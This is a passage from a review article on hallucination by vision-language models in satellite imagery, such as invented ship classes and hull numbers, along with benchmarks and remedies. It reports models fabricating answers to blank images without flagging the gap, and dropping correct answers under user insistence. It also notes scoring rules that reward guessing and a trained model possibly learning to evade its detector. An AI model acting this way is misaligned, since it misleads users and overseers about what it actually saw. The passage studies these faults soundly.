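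| Detail crop only | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 41.8 | 67.7 |

Each crop helped on its own, and both together helped more, so both failures probably occur. The test can't show how much each failure contributes, because the finding crop also enlarges the target and the detail crop also removes distractions. The gains by type of question suggest that detail matters more. With both crops, accuracy rose from 40 to 54 per cent on colours and from 8 to 15 per cent on counting, but only from 56 to 57 per cent on positions.

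The paper also concludes that irrelevant surroundings are not the only cause of hallucinations, because the rates stayed high in the run with close-ups. But only the judges received the close-ups, so the run did not test what the models would have written with a better view.

A higher-resolution image doesn't necessarily let a model see more detail. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs*, ran three open models on XLRS-Bench, a set of questions about very large overhead images. Average accuracy was 38.3 per cent with images at 2K resolution, 39.3 at 4K and 39.8 at 8K, although the largest version has about 16 times as many pixels as the smallest. They infer that the answers depend on cues that remain visible when the images are shrunk. The models' software may also have discarded the extra detail, since most open models work on tiles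 of about 448 by 448 pixels.

Models often fail to extract detail that a person can see in the image. On Dang and colleagues' test set, RSHR-Bench, people correctly answered 93 per cent of a sample of 255 questions. The best model on the multiple-choice perception questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 35 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

### Perception in the newest models

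Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released in 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

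On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 per cent by this measure, Gemini 4 Neon scored 77 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62 per cent. On a single try across all the questions, including the text ones, the three models were right 93 to 98 per cent of the time.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon's classification gave almost the same share. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting (23 per cent).

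When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55 to 98 per cent, but its vision score rose only from 67 to 70. If the same holds for overhead images, more reasoning will do little to help a model read a blurred hull number.

Some of the weaknesses are directly relevant to reading hull numbers. Reading text in images was among the models' least accurate skills, though people found it among the easiest. In 40 per cent of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which in a hull number can be enough to identify the wrong ship.

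The exam has no category for overhead images, and many of its pictures are AI-generated. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Their results show that perception still limits the newest models, but don't include an error rate for satellite images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 perception questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

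### What the model expects

When an image gives little evidence, the model's answer depends more on what it already expects. Suppose a user names a port, and the model has learned from text that a destroyer there has a 70 per cent probability of belonging to class A and a 30 per cent probability of belonging to class B. The odds in favour of A are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior expectation with new evidence, the model should divide those odds by how many times more likely the image would be if the ship were class B than if it were class A. If class A has ten ships, all equally likely to be in port, the probability that the destroyer is any particular one of them is only 7 per cent before the image is considered.

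| Pixels favour B by | Odds of A to B | Chance of class A | Chance that one named class A ship is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 2.33 | 70% | 7% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 1.94 | 66% | 7% |
| 2.33 to 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 to 1 | 0.12 | 10% | 1% |

The model still gives the answer suggested by the port name when a blurred image favours B by only 1.2 to 1, but it answers B when a clear image favours B by 20 to 1.

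It is reasonable for a model to use the port name, as an analyst would, but misleading for it to state a probable identification as fact. Over 100 such images, a model that always gives the likelier class, class A, will be wrong about 34 times. If it also names a ship each time, about 93 of its answers will be wrong.

Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, and their expectations may be less accurate than the 70 per cent in the example. A model learns about ships from what people write, and people write more about famous ships than about their sister ships. The model can therefore treat a famous ship as more likely than its time in port justifies.

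### Taking the image away

Dang and colleagues asked the XLRS-Bench questions without the pictures, which is one way to measure how much text alone contributes. In the table, EarthDial, GeoLLaVA-8K and VHM are built for overhead images, and Qwen3-8B is a language model that can't take images.

| Model | Reasoning, with image (%) | Reasoning, without (%) | Perception, with image (%) | Perception, without (%) |
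|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 52.6 | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.5 | 50.4 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| EarthDial | 54.9 | 54.6 | 30.6 | 29.7 |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | 51.1 | 49.6 | 35.5 | 28.8 |
| VHM | 38.1 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 51.6 | – | 30.6 |

Removing the image barely lowered the specialised models' scores on the reasoning questions, and GPT-4o scored higher without it. More than half of GPT-4o's improvement came from one task, route planning, so the result is weak evidence that images harm performance. Images helped with some tasks. GPT-4o classified land use in part of an image correctly 66 per cent of the time with the image and 30 per cent without it.

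The wording of a question can give away its answer. Dang and colleagues mention a question about the colour of a plane, whose answer is "white". A language model can guess this because most planes are white. In their own test set, they replaced "plane" with a neutral phrase such as "main object". A model that describes a white plane in a free answer may likewise be reporting what planes usually look like.

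When GPT-4 answered another set of questions, LRS-VQA, without the images, it gave the right shape for 45 per cent of objects and the right colour for 31 per cent, but got none of the counts right. A model can guess an object's typical shape or colour, but scenes have no typical number of cars. A hull number is similarly hard to guess, unless the port or the ship's class narrows the choice.

A model given only the text of a question can score as well as one that also has the image. Llama3-8B, a language model, answered 31 per cent of the MME-RealWorld-RS questions correctly without images. In separate tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 28 per cent on the same collection with images.

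A model that scores the same with and without the real images may still be using them, because it might get different questions right in each case. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked at individual answers instead. They gave nine open models a blank image in place of the real one and examined 9,000 model-item pairs. In 48 per cent of cases the model refused to answer. In 28 per cent it invented an answer, even though its internal state registered the blank and its output depended on the image. Of those invented answers, 80 per cent contained no sign that anything was missing.

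Within a generation, larger models invented answers more often. The share of invented answers rose from 26 to 40 per cent between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34 to 48 per cent between two sizes of Llama 3.2. The newer Qwen3-VL invented almost none. Hong and Quan did not design the test for overhead images, and a blank picture is easier to recognise as useless than a harbour with an unreadable hull number.

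### Contradicting the image

A stronger test is to give the model text that conflicts with the image. Zhou and colleagues did this with the misleading questions in RSHalluEval, their audit of answers about overhead images. When they repeated the audit with a warning that a question might mention things that aren't in the image, the share of answers without hallucinations rose from 50 to 57 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 70 to 75 for Qwen2-VL and from 61 to 66 for VHM.

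The images were the same both times, so the wording must have caused some of the original errors. The warning may also have made the models more likely to answer "no" in general, which would raise their scores on questions about absent objects without improving how they read the image.

Zhou and colleagues also traced one wrong answer through a model's layers, or successive processing stages. The correct word, "No", had a high probability in several later layers, but "Yes" overtook it at the last one. They suspect that the model gives too much weight to text at that point. Mixing selected earlier layers into the output raised the share of answers without hallucinations by only 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points across three models. Either this mechanism explains few of the errors or the correction is crude.

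The largest effects come from ordinary photographs. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 of their models had answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. In one example, they posed as an expert in image processing and claimed that the highest bird in the picture, which was in flight, was sitting with its wings folded.

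After one message, average accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85 per cent of its answers, GPT-4o 70 per cent and GPT-4o-mini only 16 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80 to 87 per cent when the messages contained reasons or appeals to expertise or emotion, but 26 per cent when they contained only insistence. All the models had read these pictures correctly beforehand, so weak visual evidence can't explain the drop.

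The experiment probably exaggerates what a false caption would do to a current model. Zhang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and argued for the most plausible wrong option. They also sent their messages as user objections after the model had answered, whereas a caption usually comes with the image. Still, an analyst who replies "No, that's definitely the Lincoln" applies much the same pressure as those messages did.

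One test is to alter a familiar object so that the picture itself contradicts the usual answer. A model that relies on memory will give that answer anyway instead of reporting the change. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a related error in 8 per cent of wrong answers, where the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the detail that had changed. That figure includes text-only riddles, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook a change in a picture. The audit proposed earlier would apply the same test to ships with repainted deck numbers.

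### From a class to a hull number

Each word of a model's answer depends on the words before it, so an early guess can shape the rest. Suppose a model is given the blurred image from the two-class example and begins, "This is a class A destroyer." Class B had a 34 per cent chance before that sentence, but a class B number would now contradict the text, so the model will almost certainly pick a number from class A. A reader may take the agreement between class and number as confirmation, but it adds no evidence, because the model picked the number to match the class. The chance that both are right is still 0.66 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent.

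Liu and colleagues call this kind of spread "snowballing". They report a strong correlation in RSHBench between invalid reasoning and factual errors, particularly wrong objects and attributes, but give no coefficient. A rough check using their published rates for eight models gives a correlation of about 0.7 between invalid reasoning and wrong attributes, but only about 0.2 between invalid reasoning and wrong objects. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, and the link could be stronger within individual answers than between models.

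GPT-4o's results show why finding two kinds of error in the same answer is little evidence that one caused the other. The judges flagged 176 of its answers, finding a factual error in 174 and a logical error in 78, so at least 76 answers contained both. But since nearly every flagged answer had a factual error, this overlap would appear even if factual errors never led to logical ones. Of the flagged answers, 98 had no logical error, so a mistake about what is in the image often doesn't lead to one.

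An experiment could show whether the first words of a model's answer cause it to misidentify ships. Researchers would start the answer with the right class, a wrong class or no class, and let the model continue from the same image. If the model gave a number from the class already written instead of the legible number on deck, the early words would be causing the error. The risk of this error is greater in an agent such as VICoT, whose language model never sees the image.

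### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how developers score models. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. A guess with a 7 per cent chance of naming the right ship, for example, scores 0.07 points on average, while declining scores none. If developers train on these scores, or use them to choose which version to release, they will favour models that guess. Deducting points for wrong names could reverse that preference.

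The text-only runs by Dang and colleagues seem to show how scoring can reward guessing. The models were given questions from MME-RealWorld-RS without the images, so "I can't tell" would have been a reasonable reply to most of them. Llama3-8B scored 31 per cent and GPT-4o only 2 per cent. Random guesses on a multiple-choice test would score far more than 2 per cent, so GPT-4o probably declined most of the questions. A ranking based on these scores would put Llama3-8B, the model that guessed, well ahead.

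In their later paper, Liu and colleagues make a related argument about overhead images. Developers often refine models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs. The reward commonly depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward for a correct answer even if it invented an object to support it. Of 20,000 answers the group collected from its own model, 13,250 were wrong or contained a suspected hallucination. But the group had trained that model only to imitate worked examples and had not yet begun its own reinforcement learning, so the count doesn't show that rewards caused the errors.

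The incentive argument explains why a model answers at all, but not why it writes "112" rather than "113". The name itself still has to come from expectations learned from text or from a misread digit. A model also has to recognise that it can't see something before it can decline, so one that confidently mistakes a 3 for an 8 would give the wrong number under any scoring rule. Models tested on RSHBench were instructed to say when the image was not enough, yet about half of their responses still contained a hallucination.

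Developers also seem able to reduce guessing without waiting for public tests to change. The models in Hong and Quan's test refused to answer almost half the time, and Qwen3-VL nearly stopped inventing answers to blank images. Models from different companies face the same public tests but differ in how often they express doubt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of their failures, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

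## Changes to the model, the image and the prompt

Most remedies tried on overhead images either give the model a better view or make it rely less on learned associations. Researchers usually counted hallucinations of every kind when testing these remedies, so a large overall improvement may include little improvement in naming ships and aircraft.

### Zooming in

RADAR, which Liu and colleagues published with RSHBench, lets a model choose its own close-ups without any extra training. It uses the model's attention to decide where to crop. Attention alone is a poor guide, because large or bright objects attract it whatever the question is. RADAR therefore divides the attention for the question by the attention for a general description of the scene:

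R(u) = A<sub>question</sub>(u) / (A<sub>general</sub>(u) + ε)

Here u is one cell of a grid over the image, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model puts 10 per cent of its attention on a terminal roof and 6 per cent on a ship when asked about the ship, but 20 per cent on the roof and 2 per cent on the ship when asked for a general description. The roof's ratio is 0.5 and the ship's is 3, so RADAR picks the ship even though the roof got more attention.

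The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the whole image with a prompt about where the relevant area is. RADAR calculates the ratio in each layer and combines the layers with the highest totals.
2. If the result is concentrated in one place, RADAR crops the image there. If it is spread out, the model answers from the whole image.
3. RADAR repeats the process on the crop, with a prompt about the details that the question requires. If the attention is too spread out this time, it keeps the first crop.
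4. The model answers from the final crop and the whole image, with the chosen area marked.

On RSHBench, RADAR reduced GeoZero's hallucination rate from 49.87 to 38.81 per cent (from 185 to 144 of 371 responses). Wrong attributes fell from 34 to 26 per cent and wrong objects from 33 to 28 per cent. Over-attribution, the closest category to false attribution, fell only from 18 to 16 per cent, and it barely changed (12.1 to 11.9 per cent) when the judge was GPT-5.2, which agreed best with people. One would expect this, since a close-up can show the colour of a roof but not who owns the building.

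The judges didn't all find an improvement. Gemini-3-pro, the least reliable of the three, found factual errors in 61 per cent of responses without RADAR and 64 per cent with it. Liu and colleagues write that RADAR helped every model they evaluated, but GeoZero is the only one with published hallucination rates both with and without it.

The gains in accuracy were small. GeoZero's accuracy rose from 31.6 to 32.9 per cent on LRS-VQA, from 39.0 to 43.1 on MME-RealWorld-RS and from 66.1 to 67.5 on LHRS-Bench. In one example, Qwen3-VL could not count the ships in an image, but with RADAR it correctly answered two.

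Cropping can also make answers worse. ViCrop, an earlier method, also crops according to relative attention, but it works directly from the user's question, whereas RADAR searches separately for place and detail. ViCrop lowered Qwen3-VL's score on LHRS-Bench from 65.4 to 63.5 per cent and GeoZero's from 66.1 to 65.1. Liu and colleagues, who call this unguided cropping, suggest that it can remove useful context or select the wrong area. In a harbour image, a model given a crop of the wrong ship could read the hull number correctly and still misidentify the ship the user asked about.

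Zooming adds visual evidence only if the original file contains detail that the model's software removed when it shrank the image. If the satellite recorded deck digits only 1.5 pixels high, cropping cannot make them legible. RADAR might proceed anyway, because it checks whether attention is concentrated, not whether the digits are legible.

RADAR also makes each answer slower. Judging by its equations, the model may have to process an image or a crop of it four times to choose the close-ups, and then once more to answer. RADAR needs access to the model's internal attention, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, though they can crop an image by hand.

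The 2025 paper *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* describes a simpler aid, drawing boxes around aircraft before showing the image to LLaVA, ChatGPT and Gemini. In the sample answers, LLaVA still described the boxed aircraft only as "likely passenger planes". A box shows a model where to look but adds no detail that would help it identify the type of aircraft.

### Subtracting the text prior

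Visual contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes how a model chooses each word. A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely to appear. The method calculates these scores for the original image v and for a degraded copy v′, typically one with added noise. It then combines them:

logit<sub>new</sub>(w) = (1 + α) × logit(w | v) − α × logit(w | v′)

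The number α sets the strength of the correction. A word that scores well even with the degraded copy probably owes its score to the text prior, so the subtraction lowers it relative to words that depend on the picture. In this made-up example, the model is choosing between two ship classes, and α is 1:

| Image | Logit for class A | Logit for class B | Chance of class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
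| Degraded copy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| After subtraction | 2.0 | 2.6 | 35% |

The model would have answered A, but now answers B. In terms of Bayes' rule, the degraded copy gives prior odds of about 2.7 to 1 for A, and the evidence from the original image favours B by about 2.2 to 1. The subtraction counts that evidence twice, so it now favours B by about 5 to 1. This helps if the model was giving the image too little weight. If it was already weighing the image properly, it becomes overconfident. If it had mistaken a 3 for an 8, that mistake is also counted twice.

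The method doesn't help when the original image has no useful detail. Suppose the original is so blurred that it gives the same logits as the degraded copy, 2.0 and 1.0. The subtraction leaves them unchanged, and the model still names class A with 73 per cent confidence.

Zhou and colleagues, who built RSHalluEval, object that most contrastive methods have to run the model several times. Their alternative uses provisional word scores from the model's own late layers, so it needs no second image. For each of three layers, they calculate how much the model relies on the picture:

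b = a<sub>image</sub> / a<sub>text</sub> − 0.1 × a<sub>text</sub>

Here a<sub>image</sub> and a<sub>text</sub> are the attention on the image and on the user's text. The method keeps up to two layers with a higher b than the final layer, and drops any whose favoured words are very unlikely in the final layer. It then blends the scores:

logit<sub>new</sub> = (1 − r) × logit<sub>final</sub> + r × logit<sub>earlier</sub>

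If the final layer scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, while the earlier layers score them at 1.0 and 2.5, an r of 0.5 gives 1.5 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", which changes the model's answer to "no".

Two of the three models got worse when the researchers mixed in randomly chosen layers, so averaging alone doesn't explain the small gains noted earlier. Most of the improvement was on questions about whether an object was present. When the models always chose the most likely word, scores on questions about object attributes changed by about 0.3 points or less.

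Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method works best for choices between two answers, such as yes and no. A question about a hull number has many more possible answers. The method needs different settings for each model, with r ranging from 0.3 to 0.8. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on identifying scenes from 61 to 54 per cent.

### Warnings and descriptions in the prompt

Users who can't change a model can still change the prompt. Besides the warning about false premises discussed earlier, Zhou and colleagues tried asking the model to describe the image first. The model wrote one sentence about the land use, the main objects and their locations, and the researchers then gave it that sentence along with the original question.

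On its own, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucination-free answers from 50.1 to 47.8 per cent. Qwen2-VL's overall score hardly changed, but its score on object attributes fell from 59 to 54 per cent. A likely reason is that any mistake in the description becomes part of the next prompt, much as VICoT's language model had to rely on whatever descriptions it was given.

The warning and the description together raised LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucination-free answers from 50.07 to 60.90 per cent. This is a gain of 10.8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 21.63 per cent (60.90 / 50.07 = 1.2163). The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 21.63 figure in percentage points. For Qwen2-VL and VHM, the warning alone worked about as well as both prompts together.

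The warning takes almost no effort to add, but it may help less with names than these scores suggest. Many RSHalluEval questions are about objects that aren't in the image, which is the problem the warning describes. If a user asks "Which ship is this?" about a picture of a ship, the premise is true, and the model can accept it and still invent the name.

### Training on misleading questions

Training can teach a model to correct false premises without a warning in each prompt. Pang, Weng and colleagues trained VHM on both factual and deceptive questions. Zhou and colleagues later built RSHalluShield, a set of 30,000 question-answer pairs about 1,292 overhead images. Half the questions are ordinary, and the other half mention something false, such as an absent object or a wrong colour, with answers that correct the mistake.

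Qwen-VL-Max generated the 30,000 pairs using detailed captions written by human experts. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs and found 86 correct. If that sample is representative, about 4,200 pairs contain errors, which the trained model may learn to repeat.

After training on the set, Qwen2-VL gave hallucination-free answers to 77.3 per cent of RSHalluEval questions, up from 70.4. The gain of 6.9 points was uneven:

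| Type of question | Before (%) | After (%) | Extra hallucination-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attributes, such as resolution | 62 | 90 | 41 |
| Scene | 78 | 78 | −1 |
| Object existence | 82 | 88 | 45 |
| Object attributes | 59 | 63 | 25 |
| Relations between objects | 58 | 72 | 29 |

Questions about image attributes, such as whether a picture is in colour, make up only 7 per cent of the test but account for 41 of the 139 extra hallucination-free answers. Recognising colour is useful, but it is a much simpler task than identifying a ship. The gain on questions about object attributes, which require finer observation, was much smaller.

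Qwen-VL-Max also assigned these scores, so the trained model had learned from answers written by its own judge. This could have raised its score without making its answers more accurate. Human experts did not score the trained model's answers.

It is also unclear how much the misleading questions contributed, because Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without them. They varied the questions' share of the training set only between 47 and 60 per cent, and the overall score stayed between 76.0 and 77.3 per cent.

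The training did little or no harm to other abilities. On RSVQA-HR, a set of questions about high-resolution images, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 67.1 to 67.6 per cent on the presence of objects and from 70.3 to 75.5 per cent on comparisons. Its accuracy at drawing boxes around described objects rose from 77.2 to 78.0 per cent after further training on that task. On the low-resolution version of the question set, the paper reports that the average rose from 92.11 to 92.71, but the individual scores behind the first figure average 92.70, so there was practically no change.

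A ship-naming version would need many pictures of ships with reliable names, and pictures where the correct answer is that the name isn't visible. *Foundation Models for Remote Sensing* (2025) attributes the weak generalisation of specialised models to a shortage of overhead images with detailed descriptions. RSHalluShield has about 23 question-answer pairs per image, which increases the amount of training text but not the number of ships.

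### Training a model to revise its reasoning

After RADAR, Liu and colleagues developed FaithRS, a method that trains a model to correct unsupported statements in its reasoning. They collected several models' answers to 5,000 questions about overhead images and had three judge models label the hallucinations. They then used about 43,000 labelled answers to train a small detector that identifies the type of error, its cause and the relevant visual evidence.

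During training, the main model answers a question and the detector checks its reasoning. The next step depends on the result:

- **No hallucination:** the model keeps its response.
- **Hallucination and a wrong answer:** the model rewrites both the reasoning and the answer.
- **Hallucination but a right answer:** the model rewrites the reasoning and keeps the answer.

The reward for the final response gives 40 per cent of its weight to a correct answer, 20 per cent to reasoning without hallucinations and 20 per cent to improving on the first draft. The remaining 20 per cent is for following the format and not making a correct answer wrong.

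Liu and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. Average accuracy on four collections rose from 47.3 to 58.9 per cent for the version with 0.8 billion parameters, from 64.6 to 70.5 for the one with 4 billion and from 68.9 to 72.2 for the one with 9 billion. Much of the gain came from one collection, RSVQA-HR. Without it, the largest version's average fell from 69.3 to 69.0 per cent, because its score on MME-RealWorld-RS dropped from 62.1 to 57.5.

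Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model hallucinates less. The direct evidence of fewer hallucinations comes from the training of the smallest model, where the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 85–90 per cent to below 10 per cent. But this fall was measured on training questions, by the same detector that guided the revisions, so the model could have learned to write text that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not the image supports it.

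The hallucination rate of the first drafts fell much less, from about 90 to about 80 per cent, on questions selected for being hard. The large reduction therefore depended on feedback from a detector that had the correct answer to each question. Someone trying to identify an unknown ship has no correct answer to give the detector. RSHBench scores would have been a more independent test, but Liu and colleagues report none for the trained models.

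The reward also does little to discourage over-attribution, which it treats as the mildest error. A response with only this fault still gets 0.475 out of 1 for faithful reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the 9-billion-parameter model correctly locates a white building but describes the area around it as a coal or ore store, which the image can't confirm.

### Scale, maps and expert descriptions

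Adding information to the prompt or the training data can help a model interpret an image, or it can merely bias the model toward a particular answer. Ground sample distance is one of the more promising additions because it lets a model convert pixels into metres. In Tanner's example, a Boeing 737 is about 40 m long and should span roughly 130 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel.

Tanner's team included the ground sample distance in prompts for a follow-up to its RarePlanes test, prepared for the SPIE Defense and Security conference in April 2026. The study also covered example images and questions in several steps. Tanner writes that early results suggest better prompts can improve performance. He gives no figures, so it isn't known how often stating the ground sample distance would keep a model from confusing large and small aircraft.

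A scale stated in the prompt strengthens the visual evidence only if it matches the image the model receives. If software halves the width of the image, the 737 spans 65 pixels, and each pixel covers 0.6 m. If the prompt still gives 0.3 m per pixel, the airliner would appear to be about 20 m long. To check whether a model measures the aircraft, researchers could state a false scale and see whether its size estimates change in proportion.

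Even a correct scale can only narrow the possibilities. It can help distinguish a small civil aircraft from an airliner, but not an Il-76 transport from an Il-78 tanker, which has the same airframe, or a ship from its sister ship.

Maps can supply facts that an image can't show, such as whether a building is a school. In *fMoW-mm*, Anderson, Cha and colleagues (2025) used maps and other records to write more detailed captions for satellite images, then trained a vision model on the captioned images. With only a few labelled examples of each kind of object, it detected objects better than models trained on much larger collections of captions.

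That result suggests that richer captions can improve how well a model reads images, but it doesn't show whether they help the model name things correctly. Training on many captions with names taken only from a map may also teach a model to give names that the image doesn't support. When the map is in the prompt instead, the user can see where the name came from, but the name still doesn't come from the image. If the map is out of date, the model may repeat its error.

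Labelled example images give the model something to compare with the target. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, describe their earlier system SAR-RAG, which finds similar radar images of known vehicles and gives them to the model with their records. The images add visual evidence if the model compares shapes, but if it only copies the label of the closest match, it will mislabel any type of vehicle that has no example in the collection.

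Training on expert descriptions has produced the best published results for naming ships. For IFShip, Guo and colleagues listed features that can distinguish types of warship, such as a flight deck or a turret. People then recorded which of these features were visible in each training picture. GPT-4 wrote dialogues that discussed the visible features first, then the image quality, and only then the type of ship.

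These descriptions can strengthen the visual evidence because they connect each name to features visible in that picture. They may account for much of IFShip's large lead over the version trained with simpler dialogues, although the two sets of dialogues also differed in ways other than the list of features.

Cruisers, destroyers and frigates share the same list of features, so the descriptions can't separate them. Landing ships and depot ships also have identical lists, which may help explain why IFShip named only 15 per cent of landing ships correctly. Without some other visible difference, the model's choice between such types will depend on its prior probabilities for them.

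The method took more human work than writing a prompt. Building the dataset took about 18 days, while training took six hours on one graphics processor. Extending the descriptions to ship classes would require features such as the arrangement of funnels and missile launchers, and even those would not distinguish sister ships.

### How the remedies compare

The trials used different models and tests, so their raw scores can't be ranked directly. A rough comparison is the share of hallucinated answers that each remedy removed:

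| Remedy | Model | Answers with hallucinations, before (%) | After (%) | Share removed (%) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | GeoZero | 50 | 39 | 22 | Extra processing and access to attention |
| Blending layers | GeoChat | 60 | 57 | 4 | Access to layers and settings for each model |
| Warning | Qwen2-VL | 30 | 25 | 14 | One instruction |
| Warning and description | LLaVA-1.5 | 50 | 39 | 22 | An extra answer for each question |
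| RSHalluShield | Qwen2-VL | 30 | 23 | 23 | Training data and retraining |

Even the best of these remedies left more than three-quarters of the hallucinated answers uncorrected. For Qwen2-VL, which was scored on the same test by the same judge in both trials, a single warning produced about 60 per cent of the gain from training on 30,000 question-answer pairs. For a user with limited resources, the warning and a careful crop are a good place to start.

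IFShip is the only one of these methods with a published score for naming ships in satellite images, and that score covers ship types, not classes or hull numbers. Tanner's team tested prompts on aircraft types, but he gives no results. The trials of RADAR, FaithRS and the remedies proposed by Zhou and colleagues include no separate scores for naming ships or aircraft.

The audit of invented hull numbers proposed earlier could fill this gap. A useful remedy would help a model read more of the legible numbers without inventing readings for more of the illegible ones. Tests of zooming especially need to measure both effects, because a close-up of a blurred number could make a model more likely to guess.

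## Declining to name, and checking names against outside records

A model that can't identify a particular destroyer can still usefully answer "destroyer". Analysts can then try to find the ship's name using measurements, radio signals and other records.

### Choosing how specific to be

In abstention by level, the model gives the most specific name that its evidence supports. A scoring rule can define how much evidence is enough. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point for "warship", 2 for "destroyer", 3 for the class and 4 for the named ship, and a wrong answer could lose four times the points that a correct answer at the same level would earn.

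| Answer | Chance of being right | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | 97% | 1 | −4 | 0.85 |
| Destroyer | 92% | 2 | −8 | 1.2 |
| Class | 50% | 3 | −12 | −4.5 |
| Named ship | 15% | 4 | −16 | −13 |

"Destroyer" has the highest expected score (0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 8 = 1.2), so the model should give that answer. An answer worth v points with a probability p of being right has an expected score of v(5p − 4), which is positive only when p is above 80 per cent. Giving no answer scores zero, which is better than the expected score for naming the class or the ship here. A test that credits only the exact name and deducts nothing for errors rewards guessing the ship's name, even with a 15 per cent chance of being right.

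The penalty depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. If a wrong answer lost 20 times the points, "destroyer" would have a negative expected score and "warship" would be the best answer, with an expected score of 0.37.

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) applies a similar idea to image classifiers, using a confidence threshold instead of points. The program starts with the most likely individual name and moves to broader categories until its confidence reaches the threshold. Its confidence in a category is the sum of its confidence in each individual name within it. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it would pass over the ship and the class in the table and stop at "destroyer".

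One of their classifiers made errors on 13 per cent of images when it always gave the most specific label. With a threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 4 per cent and it kept 80 per cent of its specificity. They measure specificity as 1 − log n / log N, where n is the number of individual names in the chosen category and N is the number on the whole list. On a list of 100 ships, the name of a ten-ship class would score 0.5. A classifier has a probability for every name on its list, but a chatbot answering freely usually provides neither a list nor probabilities.

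A model can also be too cautious, since a label like "object" is always correct but rarely helpful. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that, on sets of very similar categories, almost 75 per cent of predictions were generic. The best of 64 attempts at each picture was both more specific and more often correct, so the model could sometimes have given a more specific name. But a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which attempt is best.

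Biology offers a useful comparison because every animal can be named at several levels. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models named the phylum correctly 72.5 per cent of the time on average, the family 38.2 per cent and the species' scientific name 12.3 per cent. Even the phylum score overstates their ability, because half the images showed chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. With the fourfold penalty for wrong answers, the average model would lose points at every level if it named every animal. To gain points, it would have to answer only for the animals and levels where it is reliable.

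### Whether the confidence figures are right

Choosing the best answer from the scoring table depends on accurate percentages. Suppose the model reports 95 per cent confidence in the named ship instead of 15. The expected score for naming the ship would then be calculated as 3 points, so the model would give the name. The true expected score is still −13. A model that reports the same high confidence at every level of detail will always choose the most specific name.

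A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, for example 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Researchers often measure this by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, a figure called the expected calibration error. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked models to state their confidence on several sets of questions. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the error was 0.047 for OpenAI's o3, 0.321 (an average gap of about 32 percentage points) for GPT-4.1 and 0.496 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

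A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another. The calibration error for o3 rose to 0.242 on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports errors on MMBench, another general test, of about 0.04 to 0.05 for closed models and 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A model with a low calibration error may still give no help in deciding which names to reject. If it names 90 per cent of ships correctly and always reports 90 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong names. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested whether Qwen2-VL-2B had more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. The model's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer in about 49 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. Its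 internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities it gives to possible words, was higher for the correct answer in 92 per cent.

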